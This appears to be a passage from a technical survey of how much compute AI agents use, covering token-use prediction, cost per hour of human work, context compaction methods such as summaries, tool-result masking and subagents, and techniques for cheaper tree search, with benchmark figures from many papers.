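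Bai and colleagues also asked the models to predict their own token use. The models could inspect the code first, but the correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and all eight models underestimated their use, especially of input tokens. Making the prediction cost less than 6% as much as the task itself with GPT-5.2, 32% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and more than 200% with Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. In Smith (2026), *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, Jiaxin Pei, one of Bai's co-authors, calls this unpredictability the "fundamental bottleneck" for charging customers by result, since the seller learns the cost only afterwards.

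### Tokens and human working time

The time a task takes people predicts token use better over a wider range of tasks. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared 289 software and cybersecurity tasks that took people from minutes to many hours. For each task, it recorded the fewest tokens used in any successful run. This minimum grew as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes people ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times the tokens.

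AISI's own examples imply steeper growth than that. In them, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. Going from a minute to an hour would then multiply token use by about 1,000, which implies an exponent of about 1.7. One of AISI's cyber exercises fits the lower range better. It would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, or about 1.5 million per hour of expert time.

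An exponent of 1 or less is surprising if re-reading the context makes tokens grow with the square of the number of steps. Compaction, which replaces a long context with a summary, may explain part of it. In the closely related experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, the agent program summarised the context whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, which keeps token use on long runs close to linear in the number of steps. The number of steps an agent needs may also grow more slowly than the time a person needs for the same tasks.

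These minimums leave out failed runs and successful runs that used many more tokens. Completing long tasks reliably requires a much higher token limit. For the best current models, AISI found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task extended the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The limit rose 20-fold for a sevenfold increase in task length, so it grew roughly as task length to the power of 1.5. Most runs wouldn't reach the limit, so average token use probably rose less steeply.

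An earlier analysis by AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the benchmark success rate by about the same amount, so steady progress required exponentially larger budgets. This can happen even when each task's cost is proportional to its length. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks that take 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 minutes, and each needs one unit of compute per minute. Each doubling of the budget then solves one more task.

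On open-ended tasks, the number of tokens needed depends on how good the answer has to be. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured the quality of agents' work in Elo points, the chess rating system, at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Sampling independent answers and keeping the best gains 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten times as many answers beats the best of the smaller set ten times out of eleven. The agents kept improving, but at the largest budgets all of them gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase. By then, building on earlier results was no better than making fresh attempts.

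### Cost per hour of human work

An agent can handle longer tasks and still become less economical if its cost rises faster than the cost of the human work it replaces. Ord examined this using METR's curves of how time horizon grew with budget for models up to GPT-5, dividing budget by horizon to get a cost per hour of human work. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 per hour at two hours, which is about what a software engineer costs. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising as horizons grew.

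Greenblatt objects in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) that total spending can rise either because agents take on larger tasks or because they cost more relative to humans doing the same work. An agent that uses eight times as much compute on an eight-hour task as on a one-hour task costs the same per hour of human work. Only spending that rises relative to the human cost makes agents less competitive. Greenblatt expects a model's costs to grow in proportion to task length at first and much faster near the limit of its ability, with better models extending the proportional range. Greenblatt invented the post's curves to illustrate this idea, but AISI's exponents are consistent with it for tasks that models can solve.

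Ord answered that in the early part of METR's curves, the horizon grows even faster than in proportion to compute, and for some models as the fifth power of compute or faster. But the lowest cost per hour that each model reaches could still be rising from one model to the next. Greenblatt replied that METR cut runs off early to produce these curves. An agent that expects a large budget may not submit anything until late, so it looks worse at a small budget than it would if it had planned for one. Ord accepted this point.

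Dividing the budget limit by the horizon is also a problem, because the limit has to cover the longest tasks that contribute to the horizon, which can be several times as long as the horizon itself. Another reply to Ord therefore estimated the cost of each of METR's runs. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method required a budget of over $10 to reach a horizon in that range. For recent models, successful runs near the 50% horizon cost about 3% of what a human would, with no upward trend.

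The second estimate is more convincing because it prices the work actually done, but it relies on approximate token prices and mostly on successful runs. If each attempt costs 3% of what a person would, a company could pay for 33 attempts before a person became cheaper, provided it could tell which attempts had failed. If failures were random, 33 attempts would be enough for tasks about five half-lives long. METR's repeated runs suggest that failures mostly aren't random, so many of the attempts would fail in the same way.

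METR has since proposed measuring the crossover directly with an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and the human above it. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) also considers the cost of reaching a fixed score, and points out that this cost is finite only if the agent can reach the score.

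### Coordination on harder puzzles

A harder task can also change the share of a multi-agent team's computation that goes to coordination. Hao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning*, tested a system that designs a new team for each problem. One agent chooses the specialists and how they connect. The specialists write their results to a shared workspace, which an orchestrator reads to decide which specialist works next.

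The three puzzles were Game 24, where the team combines four numbers to make 24; Six Fives, where it makes a target number from six fives; and the Tower of London, where it rearranges beads on pegs in as few moves as possible.

| | Game 24 | Six Fives | Tower of London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in the team, average | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Share of tokens used by the specialists | 46.4% | 50.9% | 55.5% |
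| Orchestrator's decisions per run | 1.3 | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Decisions in successful runs | 1.2 | 1.9 | 7.3 |
| Decisions in failed runs | 1.6 | 4.5 | 9.4 |

Designing the team took 36.7% of the tokens on Game 24 and 18.9% on the Tower of London, while the orchestrator's share rose from about 17% to 25%. If the design took the same number of tokens on both puzzles, total use roughly doubled and the orchestrator's use almost tripled. In that case, the orchestrator's use grew faster than that of the specialists it coordinated, though the specialists still used more than twice as many tokens.

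This is weak evidence about the effect of difficulty, because Hao and colleagues compared three different puzzles instead of making one puzzle harder. The order of difficulty also depends on the model. Working alone, DeepSeek-V3.2 did worst on the Tower of London, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 40% of those problems and only 15% of Six Fives. The difference between successful and failed runs is more informative, since it appears within each puzzle. When a team couldn't find a solution, the orchestrator kept passing the work between agents, much as the coding agents kept reopening the same files.

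### The price of one very hard problem

For the hardest tasks, there is rarely a human completion time or a second run to compare with, but Anthropic has published the cost of one such task. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find an attack on a proposed digital signature scheme.

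The search cost $100,000 over 60 hours, or nearly $1,700 an hour. A single agent running for that long would cost about $1,100 at GPT-6 Astra's prices, assuming the pace and median token counts of the coding logs collected by Zhu and colleagues. The search therefore probably ran many model calls at once, although longer contexts and a more expensive model could explain part of the difference. At $120 an hour, $100,000 would also pay for about 830 hours of an engineer's time. That total doesn't include the researcher's work, and a budget for a similar problem would also have to cover searches that find nothing.

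## Keeping the context short

An agent that works for hours eventually fills its context window, and long before that, most of its input is text it has already read. Agent programs therefore delete old text or replace it with something shorter. This always reduces the tokens in the next call, but whether it reduces the total cost depends on the price of cache reads and how often the agent has to find lost information again.

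### Why a limit changes the kind of growth

The agent in the earlier example has a 5,000-token prompt and adds 2,000 tokens per step. Suppose the program compacts the context whenever it reaches 55,000 tokens. It keeps the prompt and the last four steps (8,000 tokens) and replaces everything else with a 2,000-token summary. The context then holds 15,000 tokens and takes 20 steps to reach 55,000 again.

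Over those 20 steps, the agent reads 15,000 + 17,000 + … + 53,000 = 680,000 tokens, an average of 34,000 per step. Each later cycle is the same, so the agent reads about 3.4 million tokens in 100 steps, compared with 10.4 million with full history, and 6.8 million in 200 steps, compared with 40.8 million. With any fixed limit, the total grows linearly with the number of steps, and a lower limit reduces only the slope.

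The bill falls by less than the token count because, in each cycle, a model has to reread the 55,000 tokens and write the summary, and the 10,000 tokens after the prompt are not yet cached. The table includes these costs, measured in full-price input tokens, with each output token counted as five.

| | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cache reads at a tenth, full history | 1.22 million | 4.44 million |
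| Cache reads at a tenth, compacted | 0.64 million | 1.29 million |
| Cache reads at a fortieth, full history | 0.46 million | 1.41 million |
| Cache reads at a fortieth, compacted | 0.39 million | 0.77 million |

At the lower cache price, compaction cuts the tokens read in 100 steps by two thirds but the cost by only 16%. If the model wrote all 10,000 tokens as a summary instead of keeping recent steps, the compacted run would cost 0.59 million, more than a run that keeps the full history.

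### Summarising the history

*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes the usual way to shorten the context. When the context passes a threshold, the program prompts a model to summarise it. The agent waits for the summary, which then replaces the history. A low threshold keeps calls short but makes the agent wait more often and risks losing more information.

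According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent programs now routinely compact their context well before the window is full, because models use long contexts less reliably. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites data on 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions. The sessions that needed compaction accounted for 44% of all tokens, and the median compaction removed 73% of the context.

Compaction saves money only if the agent makes enough calls afterward. In the example, writing the summary costs the equivalent of 10,000 input tokens, and processing the shortened text as new costs about as much again. Each later call then avoids reading 40,000 cached tokens, which saves the equivalent of 4,000 input tokens if cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the input price, or 1,000 at a fortieth. Compaction recovers its cost after about 6 calls at the first price and 21 at the second.

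Compacting the context too often can raise the cost and lower the success rate. In *CliffCompaction*, Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran the open model Kimi K2.6 on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. With full history, it solved 59% of them at $0.40 each. Summarising at 32,000 tokens cut the cost to $0.24, with a success rate of 58%. Summarising at 8,000 tokens raised the cost to $0.60 and lowered the success rate to 43%.

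### What summaries lose

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent can continue a task from a summary. They chose 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped it partway through each one, and had one of twelve models compress the history to a tenth of its length. The agent then resumed from the summary. It solved 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve models.

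The test is harsher than normal use. The coding task histories averaged only 8,800 tokens, too short for any ordinary program to compact. The agent also got no more actions than the original successful run had left, so it had no spare steps to recover. The agent failed in two main ways. When the summary omitted something, it repeated work until its actions ran out. It often stopped too early with a wrong answer when the summary presented a tentative finding as settled.

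Outside such a test, an agent can usually recover lost details, but this takes extra calls. Liu (2026), in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, cut the context of planning agents to a fifth by dropping the oldest text. GPT-5.5 completed about as many tasks as before, but its calls to look up information rose from 21 to 64. A summary of the same length that kept the relevant facts avoided most of the increase in these experiments. In a simulated household, dropping old text caused no such increase. The number of extra calls therefore depends on what the agent loses and how it can recover it.

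*Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that errors in a summary are harder to deal with than gaps, because nothing in the shortened context reveals them. Errors can also build up when each new summary includes the previous one. CliffCompaction, the method Nguyen and colleagues propose, avoids both problems by never rewriting anything. It keeps the task, recent steps and short excerpts of older ones, and deletes long tool results. At the next compaction, it discards the earlier excerpts. The agent can repeat an old command if it needs the result, but it eventually loses direct access to the early steps of the run.

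Nguyen and colleagues compared methods on KernelBench, where agents spent up to 400 steps making GPU programs faster.

| Method | Average speed-up | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the oldest steps | 2.86× | $21.52 |
| Summaries | 3.47× | $8.10 |
| Summaries, plus clearing old tool results | 3.33× | $12.84 |
| CliffCompaction | 3.58× | $8.32 |

Without compaction, 98% of runs with the same model filled its 256,000-token window before step 200. For tasks this long, the more important benefit of compaction is that the agent can continue. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), a paper on a commercial product for small models, reports that compaction saved no tokens overall, because agents kept working on tasks they would otherwise have abandoned, but the cost per solved task fell by 13%.

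### Clearing old tool results

A program can also delete old tool results instead of having a model summarise them. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on SWE-bench Verified, where tool results made up about 84% of the text in an average step. The masking method keeps the model's reasoning and commands but replaces every tool result older than ten steps with a short note that some lines were left out. The summary method has a model summarise 21 steps at a time and keeps the latest ten in full.

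Each cell gives the share of bugs fixed and the cost per bug attempted.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

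Masking and summaries each roughly halved the cost, and summaries had no consistent advantage in accuracy. Summaries didn't save more partly because, on two of the models, agents took 13–15% more steps with them than with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure and so encourage the agent to keep going. Writing the summaries took up to 7% of the total cost. In the last row, accuracy fell significantly with either method.

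Masking slows the growth of the context but doesn't stop it, because the reasoning and commands still accumulate. If 84% of each step in the worked example is a tool result, masking reduces the tokens read to about 3.7 million over 100 steps and 10.6 million over 200. The total is close to that of compaction at 100 steps but more than 50% higher at 200. Lindenbauer and colleagues therefore tried masking first and summarising only after 43 steps. On 50 tasks, this cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarising alone.

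The best window size also depends on the agent program. The ten-step window worked badly in OpenHands, which keeps failed attempts in the history. Masking matched summaries there only after Lindenbauer and colleagues retuned the window.

Satish and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with nearly 35,000 runs of three open models. The table shows the share of 100 SWE-bench Verified bugs that each agent fixed and the agent's estimated input cost relative to keeping the full history.

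| Method | Qwen3.5 | Devstral | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 53.0%, 1.00 | 55.7%, 1.00 | 41.0%, 1.00 |
| Clear tool results at a threshold | 53.7%, 0.71 | 53.0%, 0.88 | 38.7%, 0.70 |
| Clear them after every step | 51.3%, 0.95 | 38.7%, 0.91 | 41.3%, 0.78 |
| Summarise everything at a threshold | 42.0%, 0.93 | 52.7%, 0.85 | 28.3%, 0.64 |

Clearing at a threshold was the safest choice here. Full summaries did badly with two models partly because they left no recent steps intact. In a structured version of the summary, keeping those steps raised success by 7 to 9 points with all three models. The thresholds were also very low, at 13,000 to 21,000 tokens. When Satish and colleagues raised Qwen's threshold from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on a smaller set of tasks, the share solved with full summaries rose from 51% to 63%, and the cost fell from 10% above that of full history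 to 8% below it.

Results on bug fixing may not carry over to other work. On Terminal-Bench, 11 of the 12 methods lowered Qwen's success rate by 5 to 13 points. Some used a third of the tokens but took 20–80% longer, because the agents made more calls or had to wait for summaries. Satish and colleagues suspect that agents fixing bugs can recover what they need from the code, while Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks depend more on earlier results.

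### Why fewer tokens can cost more

Masking one old result at every step requires a lot of recomputation, because each edit invalidates the cache from that point on. In the worked example, a ten-step window leaves ten complete steps, or 20,000 tokens, after the latest edit in each call. The model has to process all of them without the cache, although only 2,000 are new.

| Method, over 100 steps | Tokens read | Cost with cache reads at a tenth | At a fortieth |
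|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 10.4 million | 1.22 million | 0.46 million |
| Mask one result at every step | 3.7 million | 2.0 million | 1.8 million |
| Mask ten results every ten steps | 4.4 million | 0.77 million | 0.47 million |

*Cost in full-price input tokens*

With masking at every step, the model reads about a third as many tokens as with the full history, but the run costs 63% more, or about four times as much if cache reads cost a fortieth of the price of uncached input. Masking ten results at a time is much cheaper because the model reprocesses the recent steps once instead of ten times. If cache reads cost a fortieth, however, even this saves nothing compared with the full history in a 100-step run.

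Yao, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *CADOC*, derive how many results to remove at once. Let Q be the extra cost of reprocessing the recent steps that remain, and r the cost of keeping one removable result for one more call. A larger batch spreads Q over more results but keeps each of them for longer. In a steady run, the cheapest batch size is

b = √(2Q / r)

With the example's numbers, that is about 14 results when cache reads cost a tenth of the input price, and about 29 when they cost a fortieth, because keeping old text is then cheaper.

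Measurements show the same conflict. When Yao and colleagues replaced each item in a recorded history as soon as possible, input tokens fell by 56% but the cost rose by 3.7%. Nguyen and colleagues found that on SWE-bench Verified, dropping the oldest steps to stay under 16,000 tokens cost 7–9% more than keeping the full history, while using summaries cost 23% less. In the table from Satish and colleagues, Qwen's input cost was 29% lower than with full history when the program cleared results at a threshold, but only 5% lower when it cleared them at every step.

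Shortening a tool result before it enters the context avoids this problem, since there is no cached text to change, but the saving can still be small. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) compressed tool results in Claude Code and compared the actual bills. The most aggressive setting removed 38.4% of tool-result tokens, but the bill rose by 6.8%. Tool results accounted for only about 3% of the cost, while the fixed instructions and tool descriptions accounted for 75%. The runs also averaged only about 4.5 model turns, so there was little later re-reading to reduce. In some runs, the agent needed extra searches or tests to make up for what the compression had removed.

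### Rebuilding the context at every step

Instead of waiting for a threshold, an agent can keep a short report and start each step from it. The web-research agent in *IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) works this way. At each step, the model receives only the question, its current report, and its last action with the result. It reasons, rewrites the report and chooses the next action, and then the program discards everything else.

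The agent's context never exceeds 40,000 tokens, so its total input grows linearly with the number of steps. With a limit of two steps, it answered 5.5% of a set of 200 difficult web-search questions. With a limit of 2,048, it answered 50.1% and used an average of 80 steps. (The paper's abstract gives 3.5% and 42.5%.) Trained on the same data, it scored 12.6 points higher across six benchmarks than an agent that kept its history in a 64,000-token window.

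The published results show a gain in accuracy but not a saving in money, and rewriting the report at every step could well be expensive. If the agent in the worked example kept a 2,000-token report, rewriting it would cost the equivalent of 10,000 input tokens per step, and the report and the last step would add another 4,000 as new input. With cache reads at a tenth of the normal input price, the agent would become cheaper than one that keeps its full history only after about 120 steps. As with any summary, a fact that the model leaves out of the report is also lost unless the agent finds it again.

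### Folding finished work away

The best time to compact the context is often just after the agent finishes a subtask, when it needs the result but not the files, errors and abandoned ideas that led to it. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that a program that waits until the window is nearly full leaves useless text in the context for many steps, while one that compacts at fixed intervals can interrupt the agent in the middle of a subtask.

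In context folding, the agent replaces the record of a finished subtask with a short account of its outcome. Several earlier systems trained models to do this. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) instead gave current models a compaction tool and one paragraph recommending that they use it after completing a substantial piece of work. The model writes down the goal, decisions, changed files, results and open problems, and the tool archives the rest.

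Claude Opus 5.5 used the tool well. In sessions of 101 to 115 user turns that mixed programming exercises and scientific problems, it compacted three or four times, always between tasks, and wrote summaries of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Its context stayed below 80,000 tokens. It performed about as well as it did in Claude Code and cost 34% less than Claude Code's cheapest tested setting, where the context grew to about 168,000 tokens before it was compacted.

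GPT-6.1 Sol compacted about eight times per session and wrote much longer summaries, so it cost 16% more than in OpenAI's Codex. In one session of 212 turns, it produced five times as many output tokens as in Codex and cost $26.29 instead of $12.14. Claude Haiku 5.5 never used the compaction tool. A program that relies on the model's judgement therefore needs an automatic limit as a fallback, which CTXAgent has.

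Keeping the context short, rather than keeping everything, roughly halved GPT-6 Astra's bill but left Claude Fable 5.1's almost unchanged, mainly because Fable's cache discount is deeper. Astra also solved slightly fewer of the scientific steps with a short context, 71 of 80 instead of 76. With only three sessions per model, the differences in accuracy are uncertain.

Compaction can also remove instructions that the user expects the agent to keep following. Busch and colleagues cite an earlier study in which side instructions survived about 17% of the time. In their own mixed sessions, all but one model followed standing instructions in over 99% of replies, but the models had been advised to preserve those instructions.

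### Files and retrieval

An agent loses less from compaction if it can still find the details elsewhere. In CompAct-Bench, coding agents succeeded 64% of the time when compaction happened a quarter of the way through and 86% when it happened three quarters of the way through. Over the same range, search agents' success rate fell from 53% to 35%. A coding agent's progress is already in the files it has changed, while a search agent's findings exist only in its context.

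When the coding agents got the changed files at the three-quarter point but no summary, they solved 72% of the tasks, compared with 16% when they had to start again with the same number of actions. The summary added the remaining 14 points. It can record what the files don't show, such as which fixes the agent has already rejected. A search agent can get some of the same protection by writing notes to a file as it works.

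A program can also store the text it removes. CADOC replaces long tool results, files and tables with short cards, each with an identifier the agent can use to retrieve the exact original. It makes these replacements in batches, using an online version of the rule above. On three sets of tasks, it reduced input costs by 34%, 42% and 47%, including the cost of retrievals. The agent solved 75 of 157 tasks, compared with 79 when it kept everything. *Folio* (2026) makes folded subtasks recoverable too.

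*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) found that four current models later reopened stored material from between 3.5% and 18.6% of their compactions, and these figures are lower bounds. But storage helps only if the agent detects that something is missing. If a summary is wrong but plausible, nothing prompts the agent to check the original.

### Subagents

A subagent returns only its result to the main agent, so its intermediate work never enters the main context. The main agent's cache stays valid because the program appends the result without changing earlier text.

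If the agent in the worked example has a 50,000-token context when it reaches a 20-step subtask, doing the subtask itself would take 1.38 million input tokens. A subagent that starts with a 5,000-token prompt would take 480,000. With cache reads at a tenth of the full input price, the two would cost as much as about 172,000 and 87,000 full-price tokens. At those prices, the subagent could take up to 31 steps to do the same work before it cost more.

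The main agent also saves on every later call. If it had done the work itself, its context would hold another 40,000 tokens, which would cost 4,000 to re-read each time. Re-reading a 1,000-token result from the subagent costs 100.

The saving shrinks if the subagent has to rediscover facts already in the main context. If the main agent later needs a detail that the subagent left out, it has to send another subagent to repeat part of the work, unless the first one saved its findings in a file.

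## Searching fewer branches

Shorter contexts make each model call cheaper, but a tree search can make thousands of calls for one task. Its cost per task is roughly

iterations × new nodes per iteration × cost per node

If the program searches on only some of its tasks, it uses even less compute on average. Researchers have found ways to reduce each of these terms.

### Fewer branching points

Most tree searches branch at every step, even where there is only one sensible way to continue. *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025) adds a check before each branching. The model proposes one step, and another call checks whether that step needs alternatives. If not, the program accepts the step and continues without branching. Otherwise, it generates the remaining alternatives and branches as usual.

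With five alternatives per node, a step that needs no branching takes one proposal instead of five, and the savings across the full tree are much larger. A seven-step task has 78,125 complete paths if every step branches, but 125 if only three do. The number of paths then grows exponentially with the number of uncertain steps instead of the length of the task.

Li tested the method on 100 problems from GSM8K and 100 from Math500, a harder set of math problems. Each cell shows the reduction in total running time, followed by accuracy before and after.

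| Model, and checker of steps | Search | GSM8K | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B for both | Beam | 77%, 98% → 97% | 78%, 87% → 86% |
| Qwen3-32B for both | Monte Carlo | 80%, 97% → 97% | 82%, 87% → 88% |
| Llama 3 8B, checked by Qwen3-32B | Beam | 71%, 79% → 77% | 40%, 39% → 36% |
| Llama 3 8B, checked by Qwen3-32B | Monte Carlo | 76%, 80% → 76% | 65%, 39% → 37% |
| Llama 3 8B for both | Beam | 73%, 79% → 73% | 69%, 39% → 27% |
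| Llama 3 8B for both | Monte Carlo | 75%, 80% → 68% | 81%, 39% → 36% |

Output tokens fell by 38–82%. The paper's abstract gives savings of 75–85%, which fits the Qwen results but not all of the others.

The GSM8K savings are less impressive than they look, because Qwen solved 96% of those problems in a single chain, without search. Math500 is a better test. A single chain solved 79% of its problems, beam search solved 87%, and Chain-in-Tree solved 86% in about a fifth of beam search's time.

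Li also tried sampling several steps first and branching only if fewer than half of them agreed. This usually saved less, because the program has to generate the alternatives even when it doesn't need them. In the worst case, total time rose by 63%. Li proves that the single-proposal method never makes more proposal calls than the original search, but the proof leaves out the calls that judge the steps.

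### Choosing where to search

Monte Carlo tree search gives a bonus to branches with few visits. But a language model can express one idea in many ways, and each new wording starts with no visits and a full bonus. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) analyses this problem in a simplified one-step search. If every inferior idea appears in *m* wordings, the usual rule eventually makes *m* times as many tries of inferior ideas as a rule that counts all wordings of an idea together.

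LPC-MCTS estimates how often the search has already reached similar reasoning. A small network takes the language model's internal representation of the text as input. Each time a representation occurs, the network is trained to predict a new random list of +1s and −1s from it. After *n* occurrences, the network's best prediction is the average of the *n* lists, in which the positive and negative numbers mostly cancel out. The mean square of that average is about 1/*n*, so its reciprocal estimates *n*. This estimate replaces the visit count in the selection formula.

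On 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the learned counts reduced generated tokens by 22% with Qwen3-4B, from 81.0 to 63.1 million, and by 42% with Qwen2.5-7B, from 44.0 to 25.5 million. Time per answer hardly changed: from 16.7 to 16.0 seconds with the first model and from 12.1 to 12.8 seconds with the second. The extra network took only 5–7% of the search time, so it doesn't explain why 42% fewer tokens saved no time.

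Accuracy rose by 2.7 and 3.8 percentage points across five mathematics competitions when Zhang and colleagues changed only the counts used during the search. On questions that required looking up facts, the gain was only about half a point. The search trees for these questions averaged 1.8 distinct branches at the first level, compared with 4.1 in mathematics, so there was less duplication to avoid. The method requires access to the model's internal representations, which providers of commercial models don't normally offer.

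Adaptive branching decides whether to start a new attempt or refine an old one. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) introduced AB-MCTS, which predicts a range of likely scores for each option, draws one random score from each range, and takes the option with the highest draw. Suppose three attempts at a program passed 20%, 30% and 80% of the tests. AB-MCTS usually refines the third, which has the highest expected score, but occasionally starts a new attempt, because the score of a new attempt is more uncertain and its draw is sometimes the highest.

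On programming contest problems, AB-MCTS with GPT-4o beat both repeated sampling and standard tree search at most budgets up to 128 calls. With DeepSeek-V3, it beat them only after 64 calls. Measuring budgets in calls rather than tokens favours AB-MCTS, because a refinement call must include earlier attempts and their test results, and so uses more tokens than a fresh attempt.

### Narrowing the search as the budget runs out

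A search that keeps opening new branches when its budget is nearly gone won't be able to finish them. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, propose the Budget-Aware Value Tree (BAVT), which picks the next node at random with a weight of

*V*^(1/*r*)

where *V* is the node's estimated value and *r* is the share of the budget that remains. The program tracks tool calls and output tokens, and *r* is the smaller of the two shares. Suppose one node has twice the value of the only other one. The program picks it 67% of the time with the full budget left, 80% with half, 94% with a quarter and 99.9% with a tenth.

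In BAVT, the same model proposes the steps and estimates their value. Models tend to overrate their own work, so BAVT has the model rate how much each step added instead of how good the whole path is. If a step added nothing, BAVT prompts the model to try a different approach.

Li and colleagues compared BAVT with a majority vote over independent attempts on questions that require several Wikipedia searches. With GPT-OSS-20B and a limit of five tool calls, BAVT answered 33.8% correctly and the vote 19.4%. The vote reached 33.4% only with 20 calls. With Qwen3-30B and five calls, BAVT scored 38.6% and the vote 28.9%, and raising the limit to 20 calls improved the vote only to 29.3%.

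They also added the parts of BAVT one at a time, using GPT-OSS-20B and ten tool calls.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts and a vote | 26.8% |
| Tree, next node chosen at random | 21.5% |
| Tree with step values | 30.9% |
| Tree with step values and the budget rule | 38.8% |

Tree search without guidance performed worse than using no tree. The full method's lead may partly come from a fallback that forces an answer when the budget is nearly gone. The vote counted only completed attempts, and Li and colleagues describe no such fallback for it. This would matter most at the smallest budget, where an attempt is most likely to run out of budget before it finishes.

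### Searching once for many tasks

When tasks are similar, a system can search on a few of them and reuse what it finds on the rest. Yu, Bastian and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization*. Their system, MCTS-RDP, turns a written description of an optimisation problem, such as how much of each product a factory should make, into code for a mathematical solver. Each path in its search tree is a plan for writing the code. The system writes and runs the code for each plan, and a model scores the result.

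The "search-then-apply" version divides 100 problems into blocks of ten. It runs a tree search on the first problem in each block and gives the best plan to the model as an example for the other nine, which the model solves in a single pass.

Yu and colleagues varied the number of problems searched from 10 to 50. Average tokens per problem rose from 7,133 to 13,956, but the share solved optimally stayed about the same, at 96% and 95%. These averages imply that a problem with a search took about 22,500 tokens and one without took about 5,400.

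The borrowed plan helps more on some tasks than others. In the main experiment with GPT-5, search-then-apply found the optimum on 92% of one set of problems, compared with 73% for a single attempt, and used 38% more tokens. On another set, it found the optimum on 78% of problems, compared with 76% for a single attempt, and used 57% more tokens. Self-Refine also reached 78% on that set, with about as many tokens as a single attempt.

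These figures may overstate the benefit, because the model that scored the plans also received the correct numerical answer, which it wouldn't have in real use.

### Cheaper nodes

Branches from the same node share everything above it, so the server can store that part of the KV cache once. At the seventh step of the earlier tree-search example, five branches share 17,000 tokens and add 2,000 each. Separate caches would hold 95,000 tokens in total, while a shared cache would hold 27,000, or 72% fewer. This is close to the 65% reduction that the KAIST study measured for LATS. Li also points to DeFT, a method of computing attention over a tree. It lets the GPU read the shared part from memory once for several branches instead of once for each.

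Customers see this sharing as cache reads. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, these reads cut the input cost of one full seven-step iteration in that example from $6.72 to about 75 cents, excluding the surcharge for cache writes. Accuracy doesn't fall, because the model reads the same text either way. As in a debate between agents, though, sibling calls can share the text only after the first of them has processed it.

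A smaller model can also do the checking, though this can reduce accuracy. In Li's Math500 test with beam search, accuracy fell from 39% to 27% when Llama 3 8B judged its own steps, below the 34% it achieved in a single chain. With the larger Qwen model as the checker, accuracy was 36%. The weak checker saved more time (69% versus 40%), but Li suggests that weak checkers approve too many steps and so cut exploration short. When running the code is enough to check a step, this trade-off can be avoided because the test needs no model call.

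### How the savings combine

Suppose a search runs 50 iterations of seven steps each, and every step takes five calls to propose options and five to score them, for a total of 3,500 calls. The next table counts each call as one unit at first, then applies four reductions one after another.

| Change | Calculation | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 50 × 70 | 3,500 |
| Branch at only three of the seven steps | 50 × 38 | 1,900 |
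| Choose nodes better and need 30% fewer iterations | 35 × 38 | 1,330 |
| Use a checker at a tenth of the price | 35 × 20.9 | 732 |
| Search on one task in ten, and make a single seven-call attempt on the rest | 0.1 × 732 + 0.9 × 7 | 79 |

Together, the changes cut the cost by a factor of 44, and the most effective one alone cuts it by a factor of about nine. The remaining cost is still 11 times that of a single attempt.

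Losses multiply too, so if each of the four changes keeps 97% of the tasks the search would otherwise solve, all four together keep 89%. Savings also overlap when two methods avoid the same waste. For example, if Chain-in-Tree already skips branching where the alternatives are similar, that leaves fewer duplicates for learned counts to remove.

### Trees and independent attempts at equal budgets

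Even a tree search that uses little compute is worthwhile only if it outperforms both independent attempts and one longer chain of reasoning with the same compute.

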